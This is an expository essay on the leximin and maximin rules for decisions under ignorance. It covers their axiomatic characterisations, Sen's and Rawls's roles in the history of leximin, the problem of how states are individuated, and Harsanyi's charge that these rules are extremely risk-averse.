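# The leximin rule and maximin's ties in decisions under ignorance

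## Maximin's ties and the leximin rule

Maximin and leximin are rules for choosing among options when the chooser knows the possible results of each option but has no probabilities for them. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. Leximin does the same, but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on until there is a difference. Leximin entered economics and philosophy around 1970 as a standard of social justice, comparing how different people fare instead of the possible results for one chooser, and is now used for decisions under ignorance as well.

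### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists set out a choice of this kind as a table. Each row is an act the chooser could take, and each column is a state, a way the world may be. Each cell holds the outcome of that row's act in that column's state. In *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 (2013) borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson. Jane is deciding what to order at a new restaurant. Monkfish is superb when a great chef cooks it but is hard to cook well, while almost anyone can make an edible hamburger.

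| Jane's order | The chef is good | The chef is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Monkfish | a superb meal | a terrible meal |
| Hamburger | an edible meal | an edible meal |
| Nothing | Jane goes hungry | Jane goes hungry |

Jane knows too little about the restaurant to say how probable a good chef is, so she faces a decision under ignorance. Gray gives three conditions for such a decision in *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, a set of university lecture slides: the outcomes differ from state to state, the chooser knows the outcome of every act in every state, and she doesn't know how likely any state is. Jane's table of outcomes is complete, so she is missing only the probabilities.

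She can still tell without them that the hamburger is better than going hungry, whoever is in the kitchen. An act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. (Gray uses "strict dominance" for what crazy88 calls weak dominance.) The hamburger weakly dominates going hungry, and is in fact better in both states. Someone who takes a weakly dominated act does worse in at least one state and no better in any other.

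That reasoning holds only if the act doesn't affect which state comes about. crazy88 gives the example of a thief who reasons that it is better to have the coat whether or not charges follow. But stealing the coat makes a charge more likely, so comparing the acts state by state is misleading.

Jane can't use dominance to choose between the hamburger and the monkfish, because each is better in one state, but she can use maximin. At worst the hamburger is edible and the monkfish is terrible, so she orders the hamburger. Maximin is often named after the statistician Abraham Wald, who made a version of it central to his theory of statistical decisions in the 1940s.

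To use maximin, Jane has to know which outcomes are better than which, but not by how much. Numbers that carry only this information form an ordinal scale, and *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* classes maximin among the rules that depend only on ordinal payoffs. The scale must cover the whole table, however. Jane can check for dominance by comparing outcomes within each column, but to find an act's worst outcome she must also be able to compare outcomes across columns, such as a meal from a good chef and a meal from a bad one.

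### Where maximin ties

Take three acts and three states, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The worst outcome of every act is 0, so maximin ranks all three equally. The tie between A and B may be acceptable, since each is better in some state, but the tie between A and C is hard to accept. A matches C in the first two states and beats it in the third, so A weakly dominates C, yet a follower of maximin has no reason to avoid C.

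Maximin's fault is limited to treating some acts as equal when they plainly aren't. It never ranks a weakly dominated act above the act that dominates it, since the dominating act's worst outcome is at least as good. And if one act is better than another in every state, its worst outcome is better too, so maximin ranks the pair correctly. But ties between unequal acts need not be rare. Suppose one state is a disaster with the same outcome whatever the chooser does, and no other outcome in the table is as bad. Then every act has the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no guidance, however much the acts differ in the other states.

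### The leximin rule

Leximin keeps maximin's first step and adds more. For an act *a* in a table with *n* states, sort the outcomes from worst to best and enter each one as many times as it occurs:

*a*₁ ≤ *a*₂ ≤ … ≤ *a*ₙ

Leximin compares acts *a* and *b* by listing the values of each act's *n* outcomes from worst to best, as *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ. Act *a* ranks above *b* if *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ at some place *k* and *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ at every earlier place *i*. If the two lists agree at all *n* places, the acts rank equally. Maximin compares only *a*₁ and *b*₁.

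The table already lists each act's outcomes from worst to best. At the first place, all three acts have 0. At the second, A and C have 5 and B has 2, so B comes last. At the third, A has 9 and C has 8, so the ranking is A, then C, then B. The 20 that B would yield in the third state doesn't affect the ranking, and neither would 20,000, because B's comparison with the other acts ends at the second place. Like maximin, leximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so replacing 0, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 20 with the numbers from 1 to 6 would leave the ranking unchanged.

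Sorting also discards the information about which outcome belongs to which state. An act D = (9, 0, 5) ties with A, although the two give different outcomes in every state. Decision theorists call this property symmetry, meaning that relabelling the states does not change the ranking.

Leximin respects weak dominance, even though weak dominance compares acts state by state and leximin ignores which state each outcome occurs in. Suppose that *a* weakly dominates *b*, and take the *k* states in which *a* does worst. In each of these states, *b* does no better than *a*. So *b* has at least *k* outcomes that are no higher than *a*ₖ, and therefore *b*ₖ is no higher than *a*ₖ. Since this holds for every *k*, the sorted list of *a* is nowhere lower than that of *b*.

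The sorted lists differ, because the numbers in *a*'s row add up to more than those in *b*'s row, and sorting doesn't change a sum. (The sum measures nothing on an ordinal scale. We use it here only to show that the lists differ.) At the first place where they differ, *a* is higher, so leximin ranks *a* above *b*.

### Striking out too much

People often explain leximin as crossing out the worst outcomes if they tie and comparing what is left. The result then depends on how much one crosses out. Let X = (0, 0, 10) and Y = (0, 5, 10), which both have a minimum of 0. Crossing out every 0 leaves 10 for X and 5 and 10 for Y. The worst remaining outcome is then 10 for X and 5 for Y, so X wins even though Y weakly dominates it. X wins because it has a second bad outcome, which was crossed out along with the first.

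The remedy is to remove only one copy of the minimum from each list. This leaves 0 and 10 for X and 5 and 10 for Y, so Y wins, as it does under the definition on sorted lists. A page of study notes, *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, treats the two procedures as separate rules. It calls the one that removes every copy of the minimum "leximin", notes that this rule violates dominance, and calls the one that removes a single copy "leximin*". In the research literature, "leximin" refers to the rule that removes a single copy.

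Striking out every copy of the lowest value is worse than maximin in one respect, because maximin ranks X and Y equally, whereas this procedure recommends the dominated act. In other cases it fails to break the tie. With (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10), it removes the zeros, then the tens, and ends with two empty lists, even though the first act weakly dominates the second.

The mistake is easy to make because "second-worst outcome" could mean the second entry in the list or the second-lowest value. Formal definitions remove this ambiguity. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) give tied entries separate ranks and note that the order among them doesn't affect the result. The two zeros of X therefore rank first and second, and 10 ranks third.

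### Sen's rule and Rawls's principle

d'Aspremont and Gevers were writing about people, not states, and so was everyone who shaped the rule in its first years. In 1968 the economist Amartya Sen taught a course on social justice at Harvard with the philosopher John Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow. As Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, tells it, Sen was then working on *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, which came out in 1970, and Rawls already had a manuscript of *A Theory of Justice*, which followed in 1971. Each read the other's draft.

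Under Rawls's difference principle, social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the worst-off. Economists turned this into a maximin rule that ranks societies by the position of their worst-off member, and this rule produces the same kind of ties as maximin does in decisions under ignorance. If the columns of the earlier table are three people and the rows are three policies, policy A leaves two people as well off as policy C does and makes the third better off. But the worst-off person has 0 under both policies, so the rule ranks them equally.

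This conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, under which one arrangement is better than another if everyone is at least as well off and someone is better off. According to *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021), Sen applied maximin repeatedly in his 1970 book, working up from the less to the more advantaged, to satisfy this principle and break the ties.

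Rawls (1999) presents the same idea in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*. He considers changes that benefit some people but leave the least advantaged where they were. To cover such cases, he states a more general principle: "first maximize the welfare of the worst off representative man", then, if that is equal, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. He calls this the "lexical difference principle" and cites Sen's book in a footnote.

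Rawls then sets leximin aside. He thinks that where the more advantaged stand to gain a good deal, there will surely be some way to improve the lot of the less advantaged too, so actual institutions won't produce the ties. He uses the simpler form for the rest of the book. Mongin and Pivato add that he reaffirmed maximin in 1974, "perhaps not without hesitation". Leximin is therefore more Sen's rule than Rawls's, though economists regularly call it Rawlsian.

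The name "leximin" came later than the rule. In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen (1974) still calls it the "lexicographic version of the Rawlsian maximin rule", or LMR. He also shows that maximin can tie two distributions when neither dominates the other. Suppose three people who get the same welfare from any given income have incomes of 1, 3 and 9. Moving 2 units from the richest to the middle person makes the incomes 1, 5 and 7. Many egalitarians would welcome this transfer. Maximin is indifferent to it because the poorest person still has 1, while the lexicographic version favours it because the second-poorest person now has 5 instead of 3.

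Two years after that paper, Sen announced in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that he would call the rule "leximin", "for brevity, and not out of disrespect". Gilardone dates the name to this paper. The name either spread quickly or was already in use, since d'Aspremont and Gevers also use it in a manuscript dated October 1976. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen described it as an established convention of social choice theory.

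Sen's list contains each person's welfare or utility, while Rawls's has an entry for each relevant social position. Although Rawls uses the word "welfare" in stating the lexical principle, he measures it by an index of primary goods, which are things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen concedes in his lecture that people often attribute to Rawls the practice of judging a society by the utility of its worst-off member, but that Rawls doesn't describe his own view that way.

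### People and states

One list of numbers can thus represent either the welfare of different people under a single policy or the outcomes one person would get from a single act in different states. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Strong Pareto for people corresponds to weak dominance for states, and symmetry corresponds to what social choice theorists call anonymity, which means that the ranking stays the same when individuals exchange positions. Sen points out that leximin requires us to be able to say that one person is better off than another, but not that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Similarly, Jane needed only an order of outcomes.

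Individual decisions and choices for societies share a structure, so a proof about one can be used for the other. Mongin and Pivato report that Eric Maskin derived leximin in 1979 from axioms for individual decisions and then used the result to characterise leximin for societies.

Rawls also supplied a philosophical link, the veil of ignorance. He imagines people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", where nobody knows who they will be. Each person the chooser might turn out to be is then a state, with its own column in the decision table, so a policy that distributes welfare among three people is an act with three possible outcomes.

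As Rawls describes it, the veil also "excludes all knowledge of likelihoods", which makes the choice resemble a decision under ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi, later a leading critic of maximin, had proposed a similar thought experiment in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. Sen stresses that the two set-ups are different. If the numbers in the table measure amounts of welfare, equal chances favour the policy with the highest average. That is B, with a total of 22 against 14 for A and 13 for C, whereas leximin ranks B last.

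There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this link. Rawls wanted to reserve the word "maximin" for the rule of choice under uncertainty, because he considered the difference principle, a principle of justice, a very different thing. He claimed only "a relation to the maximin rule", because people in the original position know too little to fill in a decision table. They can't list the possible circumstances or the outcome of each alternative in each of them. They therefore don't meet Gray's condition that the chooser knows the outcomes, and they have no list of outcomes for leximin to sort. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, accordingly presents maximin as a heuristic in Rawls's argument, not as an assumption about how the parties must reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that maximin alone cannot justify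 the difference principle.

Sen found it very unclear what people would choose in the original position, and far from obvious that prudence under imagined uncertainty is a basis for moral judgement in real life. That seems right, because a person might give priority to the worst-off out of concern for them and still take big risks with her own prospects, or she might insure herself against every risk and care little about inequality.

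Rawls's reason for neglecting ties doesn't apply to individual decisions either. He claims that institutions can usually make large gains at the top help the people at the bottom. But a chooser can't transfer the extra gain an act yields in a good state of the world to a bad one, so a decision rule has to deal with ties.

Both readings can also apply at once, as in an example from Mongin and Pivato. Two people live under one of two policies. One policy leaves the first person exposed to bad luck, such as illness or the loss of a job, and the other insures that person partly at the second person's expense. The numbers are amounts of money.

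| Policy and person | Bad luck | No bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, person 1 | −1 | 4 |
| No insurance, person 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Insurance, person 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Insurance, person 2 | 2 | 2 |

With no probabilities, one might apply maximin to all four numbers under each policy. Insurance then wins, because its lowest number is 1 and the other policy's is −1. Now suppose bad luck has a known probability of 3 in 10. One method averages each person's numbers across the states and then takes the lower average. This gives 2.5 without insurance and 2 with it, so insurance loses. The other method takes the worse-off person's number in each state and then averages across the states. This gives 1.45 without insurance and 1.7 with it, so insurance wins. The first method protects the person with the worst prospects, while the second protects whoever turns out worst off once the luck is known.

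## What leximin gains and gives up

Leximin never ranks a weakly dominated act equal to the act that dominates it, as maximin sometimes does, but it lacks two properties that maximin has. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, identified this trade-off by finding one set of axioms that only leximin satisfies and another that only maximin satisfies.

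### Maskin's axioms

Maskin considers tables with finitely many acts and states. A decision criterion selects one or more acts from every such table, and the axioms restrict which acts it may select.

| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The selected acts are the top ones in a complete, transitive ranking, which stays the same when other acts become available | yes | yes |
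| Symmetry | Relabelling the states makes no difference | yes | yes |
| Ordinality | Only the order of the outcomes matters | yes | yes |
| Weak pessimism | In at least one table, a selected act has a lower best outcome than a rejected act | yes | yes |
| Strict dominance | An act that is worse than another in every state is never among the selected | yes | yes |
| Weak dominance | A weakly dominated act is never among the selected | no | yes |
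| Independence of shared states | Adding states in which all the acts do equally well changes no choice | no | yes |
| Continuity | If outcomes approach a limit and an act is among the selected all the way, it is among the selected at the limit | yes | no |
| Split invariance | Dividing a state into copies with identical outcomes changes no choice | yes | no |

Maskin's Theorem 10 shows that only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, satisfy ranking, symmetry, ordinality, weak dominance and independence of shared states. Leximax compares the best outcomes first and works down. Theorem 11 adds weak pessimism, which excludes leximax, leaving only leximin. Theorem 15 derives maximin from ranking, symmetry, ordinality, weak pessimism, strict dominance, continuity and split invariance.

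Leximin gains independence of shared states as well as weak dominance. Maximin picks (3, 5) over (2, 9). If we add a third state in which both acts yield 0, maximin ties them, although the new state gives no reason to change the choice. Leximin picks (3, 5) in both cases, because after the 0s tie it compares the next-lowest outcomes, 3 and 2.

### From states to people

Maskin proved Theorems 10 and 11 by treating states as people, so that weak dominance becomes the strong Pareto principle and symmetry becomes anonymity. Independence of shared states becomes the condition that people who are indifferent among all the policies don't influence the choice. d'Aspremont and Gevers had shown that only leximin and leximax rank policies in a way that satisfies these conditions together with ordinality, and Maskin applied their result to states.

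A small case shows how such mild conditions lead to such an extreme rule. Suppose two acts differ in only two states, where one yields 4 and 6 and the other 1 and 9. They can't tie. If (1, 9) tied with (4, 6), it would also have to tie with (5, 7), because the four numbers come in the same order and only order matters. Then (4, 6) would tie with (5, 7), which is better in both states. So the chooser must prefer one act and decide every case with this pattern the same way, including (4, 6) against (3, 1,000,000). Always taking the higher minimum leads to leximin, and always taking the higher maximum leads to leximax.

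This argument depends mainly on ordinality. Suppose instead that outcomes have numerical utilities, and that changing the zero point or the unit makes no difference. If continuity then replaces ordinality, Maskin's other axioms lead to the principle of insufficient reason, or Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility. So ignorance of the probabilities favours leximin only if one also holds that the sizes of gains and losses don't count.

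Theorems 10 and 11 also require infinitely many levels of outcome, unless all outcomes are equally good. Suppose there are only three levels, bad, middling and good, with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. Ranking acts by their total scores satisfies every axiom in Theorem 11, but it places an act with two good outcomes and a bad one (total 2) above an act with three middling outcomes (total 1.8), whereas leximin ranks them the other way round.

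Maskin closes the gap with a weaker form of split invariance, which applies only when no outcome of one act is exactly as good as any outcome of another. Leximin satisfies it because the acts' worst outcomes then differ in value, and splitting states doesn't change which is better. The scoring method violates it. With two states, an act with two middling outcomes scores 1.2 and beats an act with one bad and one good outcome, which scores 1, but splitting the state with the good outcome reverses the ranking.

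### A jump at the limit

Leximin violates continuity, as comparing (1/*n*, 1/*n*) with (0, 1) shows. For every *n*, leximin ranks (1/*n*, 1/*n*) higher because its worst outcome is above 0. As *n* grows, this act approaches (0, 0), which leximin ranks below (0, 1). Maximin also ranks (1/*n*, 1/*n*) higher for every *n*, but it ranks (0, 0) and (0, 1) equally. Maximin therefore still allows (0, 0) to be chosen, which is all that continuity requires.

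Leximin's recommendation may depend on whether an act's worst outcome is 0 or slightly above 0, so someone who can't measure outcomes exactly has some reason to object to this jump. But maximin avoids the jump only by allowing the chooser to take a certain 0 over an act that would yield at least 0 and might yield 1.

Any rule that follows maximin when the worst outcomes differ, and also respects weak dominance, must have this discontinuity. It chooses (1/*n*, 1/*n*) over (0, 1) for every *n*, because maximin does, but in the limit it chooses (0, 1) over (0, 0), because (0, 1) weakly dominates (0, 0).

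### Alice, Bob and the football team

The loss of split invariance is more serious. In Nehama's (2016) *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, Alice chooses between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without knowing which one Bob will attend. Hearing Bach with Bob is worth 2 to her, hearing Stravinsky with him is worth 1, and going to either without him is worth 0. If we list the state where Bob goes to Bach first, Bach's payoffs are (2, 0) and Stravinsky's are (0, 1). Both have a minimum of 0, and leximin picks Bach because 2 is more than 1.

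Now Alice reflects that if Bob is the kind of person who goes to Stravinsky, she doesn't know which of two football teams he supports.

| Alice's choice | Bob at Bach | Bob at Stravinsky, supports team 1 | Bob at Stravinsky, supports team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sorted lists are now (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), so leximin picks Stravinsky. But Alice has learned nothing about where Bob will go, and his team doesn't affect her outcomes. Nehama calls a rule that depends on such information ill-defined.

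The reversal happens because leximin counts the states in which each outcome occurs. Dividing the state in which Bob goes to Stravinsky gives the Bach concert a second 0. If Alice also divided the state in which he goes to Bach by football team, each concert would have two 0s and leximin would again favor Bach.

The Laplace rule has the same weakness, which critics have long held against it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, illustrates the objection with the acts (8, 2) and (1, 7). Equal probabilities give them averages of 5 and 4. Splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5, reversing their order. So someone who rejects the Laplace rule for this reason can't consistently adopt leximin. Maskin thought that split invariance captured complete ignorance better than any other axiom on his list.

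### Why no ranking can have everything

Gustafsson proves that no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies symmetry can break maximin's ties in a way that respects weak dominance and doesn't depend on how the chooser divides up the states. The proof uses only three acts.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Act x has the same outcome in state 1 as in state 2, and so does z, so the two states can merge, which leaves x = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0). Swapping the labels of the remaining states turns each act into the other. By symmetry neither can rank above the other, so they tie, and by split invariance they also tie in the original table.

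Swapping the labels of states 1 and 3 turns z into y and y into z, so z and y also tie. Since x ties with z, x also ties with y by transitivity. But y matches x in states 1 and 3 and is better in state 2, so y weakly dominates x and must rank higher.

The proof also assumes that the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on which other acts are available. Without this assumption, one couldn't merge states 1 and 2 to compare x and z and then apply the result to a choice that includes y, which has different outcomes in those two states.

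Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz came close to this conclusion in 1972. By their theorem, which Maskin restates, a transitive ranking that satisfies symmetry, split invariance and minimal dominance can depend only on each act's worst and best outcomes. Minimal dominance means that an act never ranks below another if it is at least as good in every state. Both x and y have a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 1, so no such ranking can separate them.

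Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, gave up transitivity instead. They hold that any rational criterion for complete ignorance must allow cases where x ties with z, and z with y, but x and y don't tie. On their account, the extreme outcomes take priority and everything else has only a second-order effect, whereas axioms like Arrow and Hurwicz's give everything else no effect.

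### Three repairs compared

Any repair of maximin must give up at least one of the conditions in the proof. Leximin gives up split invariance, and two other rules give up something else. Min-then-max breaks maximin's ties by comparing the best outcomes. The protective criterion compares worst outcomes, as maximin does, but only over the states where the two acts differ.

| Rule | x against z | z against y | x against y | Condition given up |
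|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | z wins | tie | y wins | split invariance |
| Min-then-max | tie | tie | tie | weak dominance |
| Protective criterion | tie | tie | y wins | transitive indifference |

Nehama recommends min-then-max for games in which players know nothing about one another's preferences. Suppose two people want to meet at one of four places along a street. The first will go to one end or the other, depending on preferences that the second doesn't know. The two may fail to meet wherever the second person goes, so maximin ranks all four places equally, including the two in the middle, where a meeting is impossible. Min-then-max at least sends the second person to one of the ends.

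Nehama's theorem shows that min-then-max breaks as many of maximin's ties as possible under symmetry, split invariance and the minimal dominance condition just described. Any ranking that satisfies these conditions depends only on worst and best outcomes. If it also follows maximin when the worst outcomes differ, it can break ties only by comparing best outcomes, and the dominance condition rules out placing the act with the lower best outcome first. So whenever such a ranking puts one act above another, min-then-max does too.

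The theorem doesn't make min-then-max attractive. The rule picks (0, 0, 0, 101) over (0, 100, 100, 100), so a very cautious chooser becomes very optimistic as soon as the worst outcomes tie. In the earlier table with A = (0, 5, 9), B = (0, 2, 20) and C = (0, 5, 8), it ranks B first, where leximin ranks B last. It also keeps maximin's original fault when options differ only between their worst and best outcomes, so it ties (0, 5, 10) with (0, 4, 10).

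Barberà and Jackson (1988) proposed the protective criterion in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) illustrate it in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice under Uncertainty* with the acts (30, 60, 10, 50) and (30, 40, 10, 70). The two acts have the same outcomes in the first and third states, so the criterion excludes those states and compares each act's lowest remaining outcome. The first act ranks higher because its lowest remaining outcome is 50, while the second's is 40.

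Blume and colleagues report that Barberà and Jackson derived both the protective criterion and leximin from axioms. Later, Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, required strict preference, but not indifference, to be transitive. They also required a strong form of dominance, split invariance, invariance to changes of scale, and an independence condition from the statistician Leonard Savage. Only three rules meet all these conditions: the protective criterion, an optimistic counterpart they call "hazardous", and a neutral combination of the two.

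Maximin never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but its ties can still lead someone to a worse option. Suppose a follower of maximin has y and can exchange it for z. She is indifferent between them, so she may accept. She is also indifferent between z and x, so she may then exchange z for x, which is worse than y in one state and better in none. A follower of leximin would refuse the second exchange.

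Leximin and the protective criterion are nonetheless closely related. In *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, which calls the protective criterion "DiscriMin", Fortemps and Pirlot (2004) point out that leximin agrees with every strict preference of the protective criterion and adds more. These additional preferences depend on counting.

In Blume and colleagues' second example, the acts (30, 60, 10, 50) and (30, 10, 70, 10) differ only in the last three states. The lowest outcome there is 10 for both, so the protective criterion ties them. Leximin prefers the first act because it yields 10 only once, while the second yields it twice. But splitting the third state into three copies makes the first act yield 10 three times, while the second still yields it twice, so leximin then prefers the second.

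One can do the same with any two acts that differ in some state but are tied under the protective criterion. Among the states where they differ, their lowest outcomes are equal but fall in different states. By making enough copies of one of those states, one can give either act more of these lowest outcomes than the other, so that leximin prefers the other act. Leximin's preference between two acts therefore survives every splitting of states exactly when the protective criterion yields the same preference.

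### Can the problem supply the list?

One can defend leximin's remaining preferences by denying that the division into states is arbitrary. When the rule ranks policies, nobody objects that it counts people, because a society has a definite set of members. Two people in identical positions are still two people, and describing one person in more detail doesn't create another. If a decision problem had an equally definite set of states, Alice couldn't change her choice by adding football to her description of them.

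Leximin can't be applied when a chooser knows only the set of possible consequences of each act, because a set doesn't show how many times each consequence occurs. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, by Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, studies this case and finds that two axioms leave only rules based on the extreme consequences, such as maximin and min-then-max.

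When a decision has states, one natural policy is to merge those that the available acts don't distinguish. Alice would ignore Bob's team because neither concert depends on it. But the list of states then depends on which acts are available, so adding an act can change how leximin ranks the others, even if the chooser doesn't take it. If only x and z are available, states 1 and 2 merge and leximin ties x and z. If y is also available, the states separate and leximin ranks z above x.

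Gustafsson therefore considers a list in which two states are distinct if some possible act, available or not, would have different outcomes in them. This list no longer depends on which acts are available, but Gustafsson concedes that it would probably "explode the number of states". Alice could bet on Bob's football team, so the team matters again, as does anything else that someone could bet on.

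With infinitely many states, leximin may be unable to list an act's outcomes from worst to best. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, give an example in which acts and states are both integers, and act *a* yields arctan(*a* − *s*) in state *s*. Every act's outcomes get arbitrarily close to −π/2 but never reach it. Maximin treats this limit as each act's worst case and so ties all the acts, even though act 2 is better than act 1 in every state. Leximin can't break the tie in the usual way, because there is no lowest outcome to start from.

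In other problems, the list of states is short and definite. A detective may know that one of three suspects is guilty but have no idea how likely each is to be the culprit. Suppose one plan fails only if the first suspect is guilty, and another fails if either the second or the third is. If the plans are otherwise equally good, leximin selects the first plan, because it fails in only one state. But without probabilities, the detective can't rule out that the first suspect is far more likely to be guilty than the other two together. If the evidence against each suspect is equally strong, that is a reason to give them equal probabilities, and then the choice is no longer one under ignorance.

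Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign at least vague probabilities. If Schwarz is right, the detective could use those probabilities and would not need to count suspects.

The comparison with a society fails here, even when nobody disputes the list of states. All the members of a society exist, so two people in misery means more misery than one, but only one of the detective's three states is actual, so a plan that fails in two of them can fail at most once. The number of bad states matters if it is evidence of how likely a bad outcome is, and a chooser under ignorance has no grounds for thinking that it is.

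## The charge of extreme risk aversion

A chooser who ignores how likely the bad states are may give up a great deal to avoid a remote danger. Harsanyi made this objection to maximin in a 1975 review of Rawls's book. Most of it also applies to leximin, which is more vulnerable to it in one respect.

### Two jobs

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane.

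| Job | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York | alive, poor job | alive, poor job |
| Chicago | dead | alive, excellent job |

Maximin selects New York, because a poor job is better than death. Leximin does too, since it ranks two acts as maximin does whenever their worst outcomes differ. Every counterexample of this kind therefore applies to leximin as well. Harsanyi adds that a follower of maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, because a car might hit her, the bridge might collapse or the marriage might end in disaster.

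His argument starts from the premise that maximin rejects Chicago however unlikely a crash is and however much the chooser prefers the better job. He then claims that a rational choice must depend on both of these things, and calls this a continuity requirement. In its usual form, it holds that if the excellent job is better than the poor one, and the poor one better than death, then some chance of death is small enough to be worth taking for the excellent job. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 100, 90 and 0. Someone who maximises expected utility flies if the probability of a crash is below 10%. A follower of maximin refuses at one in a billion and accepts only at zero. (Leximin's jump at the limit, described earlier, concerned small changes in outcomes, not in probabilities.)

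The job offer is not a decision under ignorance, because Harsanyi stipulates that a crash has a very small probability. A defender of leximin can answer that the rule is only for people who have no probabilities. The argument therefore needs another premise, and Harsanyi supplies it by responding that nobody lacks probabilities.

### When death is possible either way

Harsanyi assumes that the chooser could die soon only in a plane crash. He doesn't discuss dropping this assumption, but doing so makes a large difference. Suppose the chooser may have an undetected heart condition that would kill her in either city.

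| Job | Fatal heart condition | The plane crashes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | dead | poor job | poor job |
| Chicago | dead | dead | excellent job |

Death is now the worst outcome of both acts, so maximin ranks them equally and the chooser may fly. She may also cross the street, since she could die even if she stayed at home. With a realistic table, maximin is hardly cautious, because death is the worst outcome of almost every act.

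Leximin breaks the tie in favour of New York, because the second-worst outcome there is a poor job, while in Chicago it is death. For the same reason, leximin rules out her crossing the street. Harsanyi's examples therefore count against maximin only if the table leaves out the ordinary ways of dying, but they count against leximin even if it includes them.

This result doesn't depend on how the chooser divides up the states. If she takes the Chicago job, she dies in every state in which she would die in New York, and in the crash as well, so Chicago always leads to death in more states. But suppose the New York job has a separate danger, such as an office fire. With this as a fourth state, each job leads to death in two states, and leximin picks Chicago for its better third-worst outcome. If the chooser then divides the crash into one caused by engine failure and one caused by bad weather,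 leximin picks New York again.

### One dose, two patients

In Harsanyi's best-known example against the difference principle, Rawls's rule of giving priority to the worst-off, someone also dies whichever option is chosen. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thinks that the drug should obviously go to A, but that the difference principle gives it to B, the less fortunate of the two.

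That verdict depends on how one compares the two deaths. Whichever patient doesn't get the drug dies now, so maximin favours B only if dying now is worse for B than for A. If the two deaths are equally bad, maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin then favours giving the drug to A, because A's recovery is better than B's extra months. Harsanyi mentions the lexical version only in a footnote, as the one Rawls favours when a more specific principle is necessary, and doesn't consider that his example might not count against it.

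An example in Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) applies to leximin as well as maximin. Some medical procedures might keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. If the people kept alive are still the worst-off, but slightly better off than they would be without treatment, both rules require the procedures.

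Rawls answers, as he did about ties, that in a just society everyone's prospects rise together. Arrow doubts this, and points out that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) instead tries to support the maximin criterion of equity without relying on the decision rule. He also replies to Harsanyi that the criterion is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor with two patients.

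Harsanyi answers in an addendum that his examples have nothing to do with scale. A large country, for example, has to decide whether to treat hundreds of thousands of patients according to how much they would benefit or how sick they are. He asks what number of people could mark the boundary between one moral principle and another. But he accepts maximin as an approximation in fields such as the study of income tax, where it has the advantage of needing less detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

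Rawls's defence can't support leximin as a rule for individual decisions. Rawls protects the principle of justice by separating it from the decision rule, which leaves the decision rule open to Harsanyi's attack.

### A cent in second place

crazy88 gives an example with smaller stakes. One act yields $1 in one state and $10,001.01 in the other, while a second act yields $1.01 in both. Leximin picks the second act, giving up a chance of an extra $10,000 to avoid losing a cent. But maximin makes the same choice, so the example doesn't show what the tie-break adds. For that, both acts need the same worst outcome.

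| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $0 | $1 | $10,001.01 |
| Safe | $0 | $1.01 | $1.01 |

Maximin now ranks the two acts equally, so someone who follows it may choose the risky one. Leximin requires the safe one, because an extra cent in the second-worst outcome outweighs an extra $10,000, or any other sum, in the third-worst.

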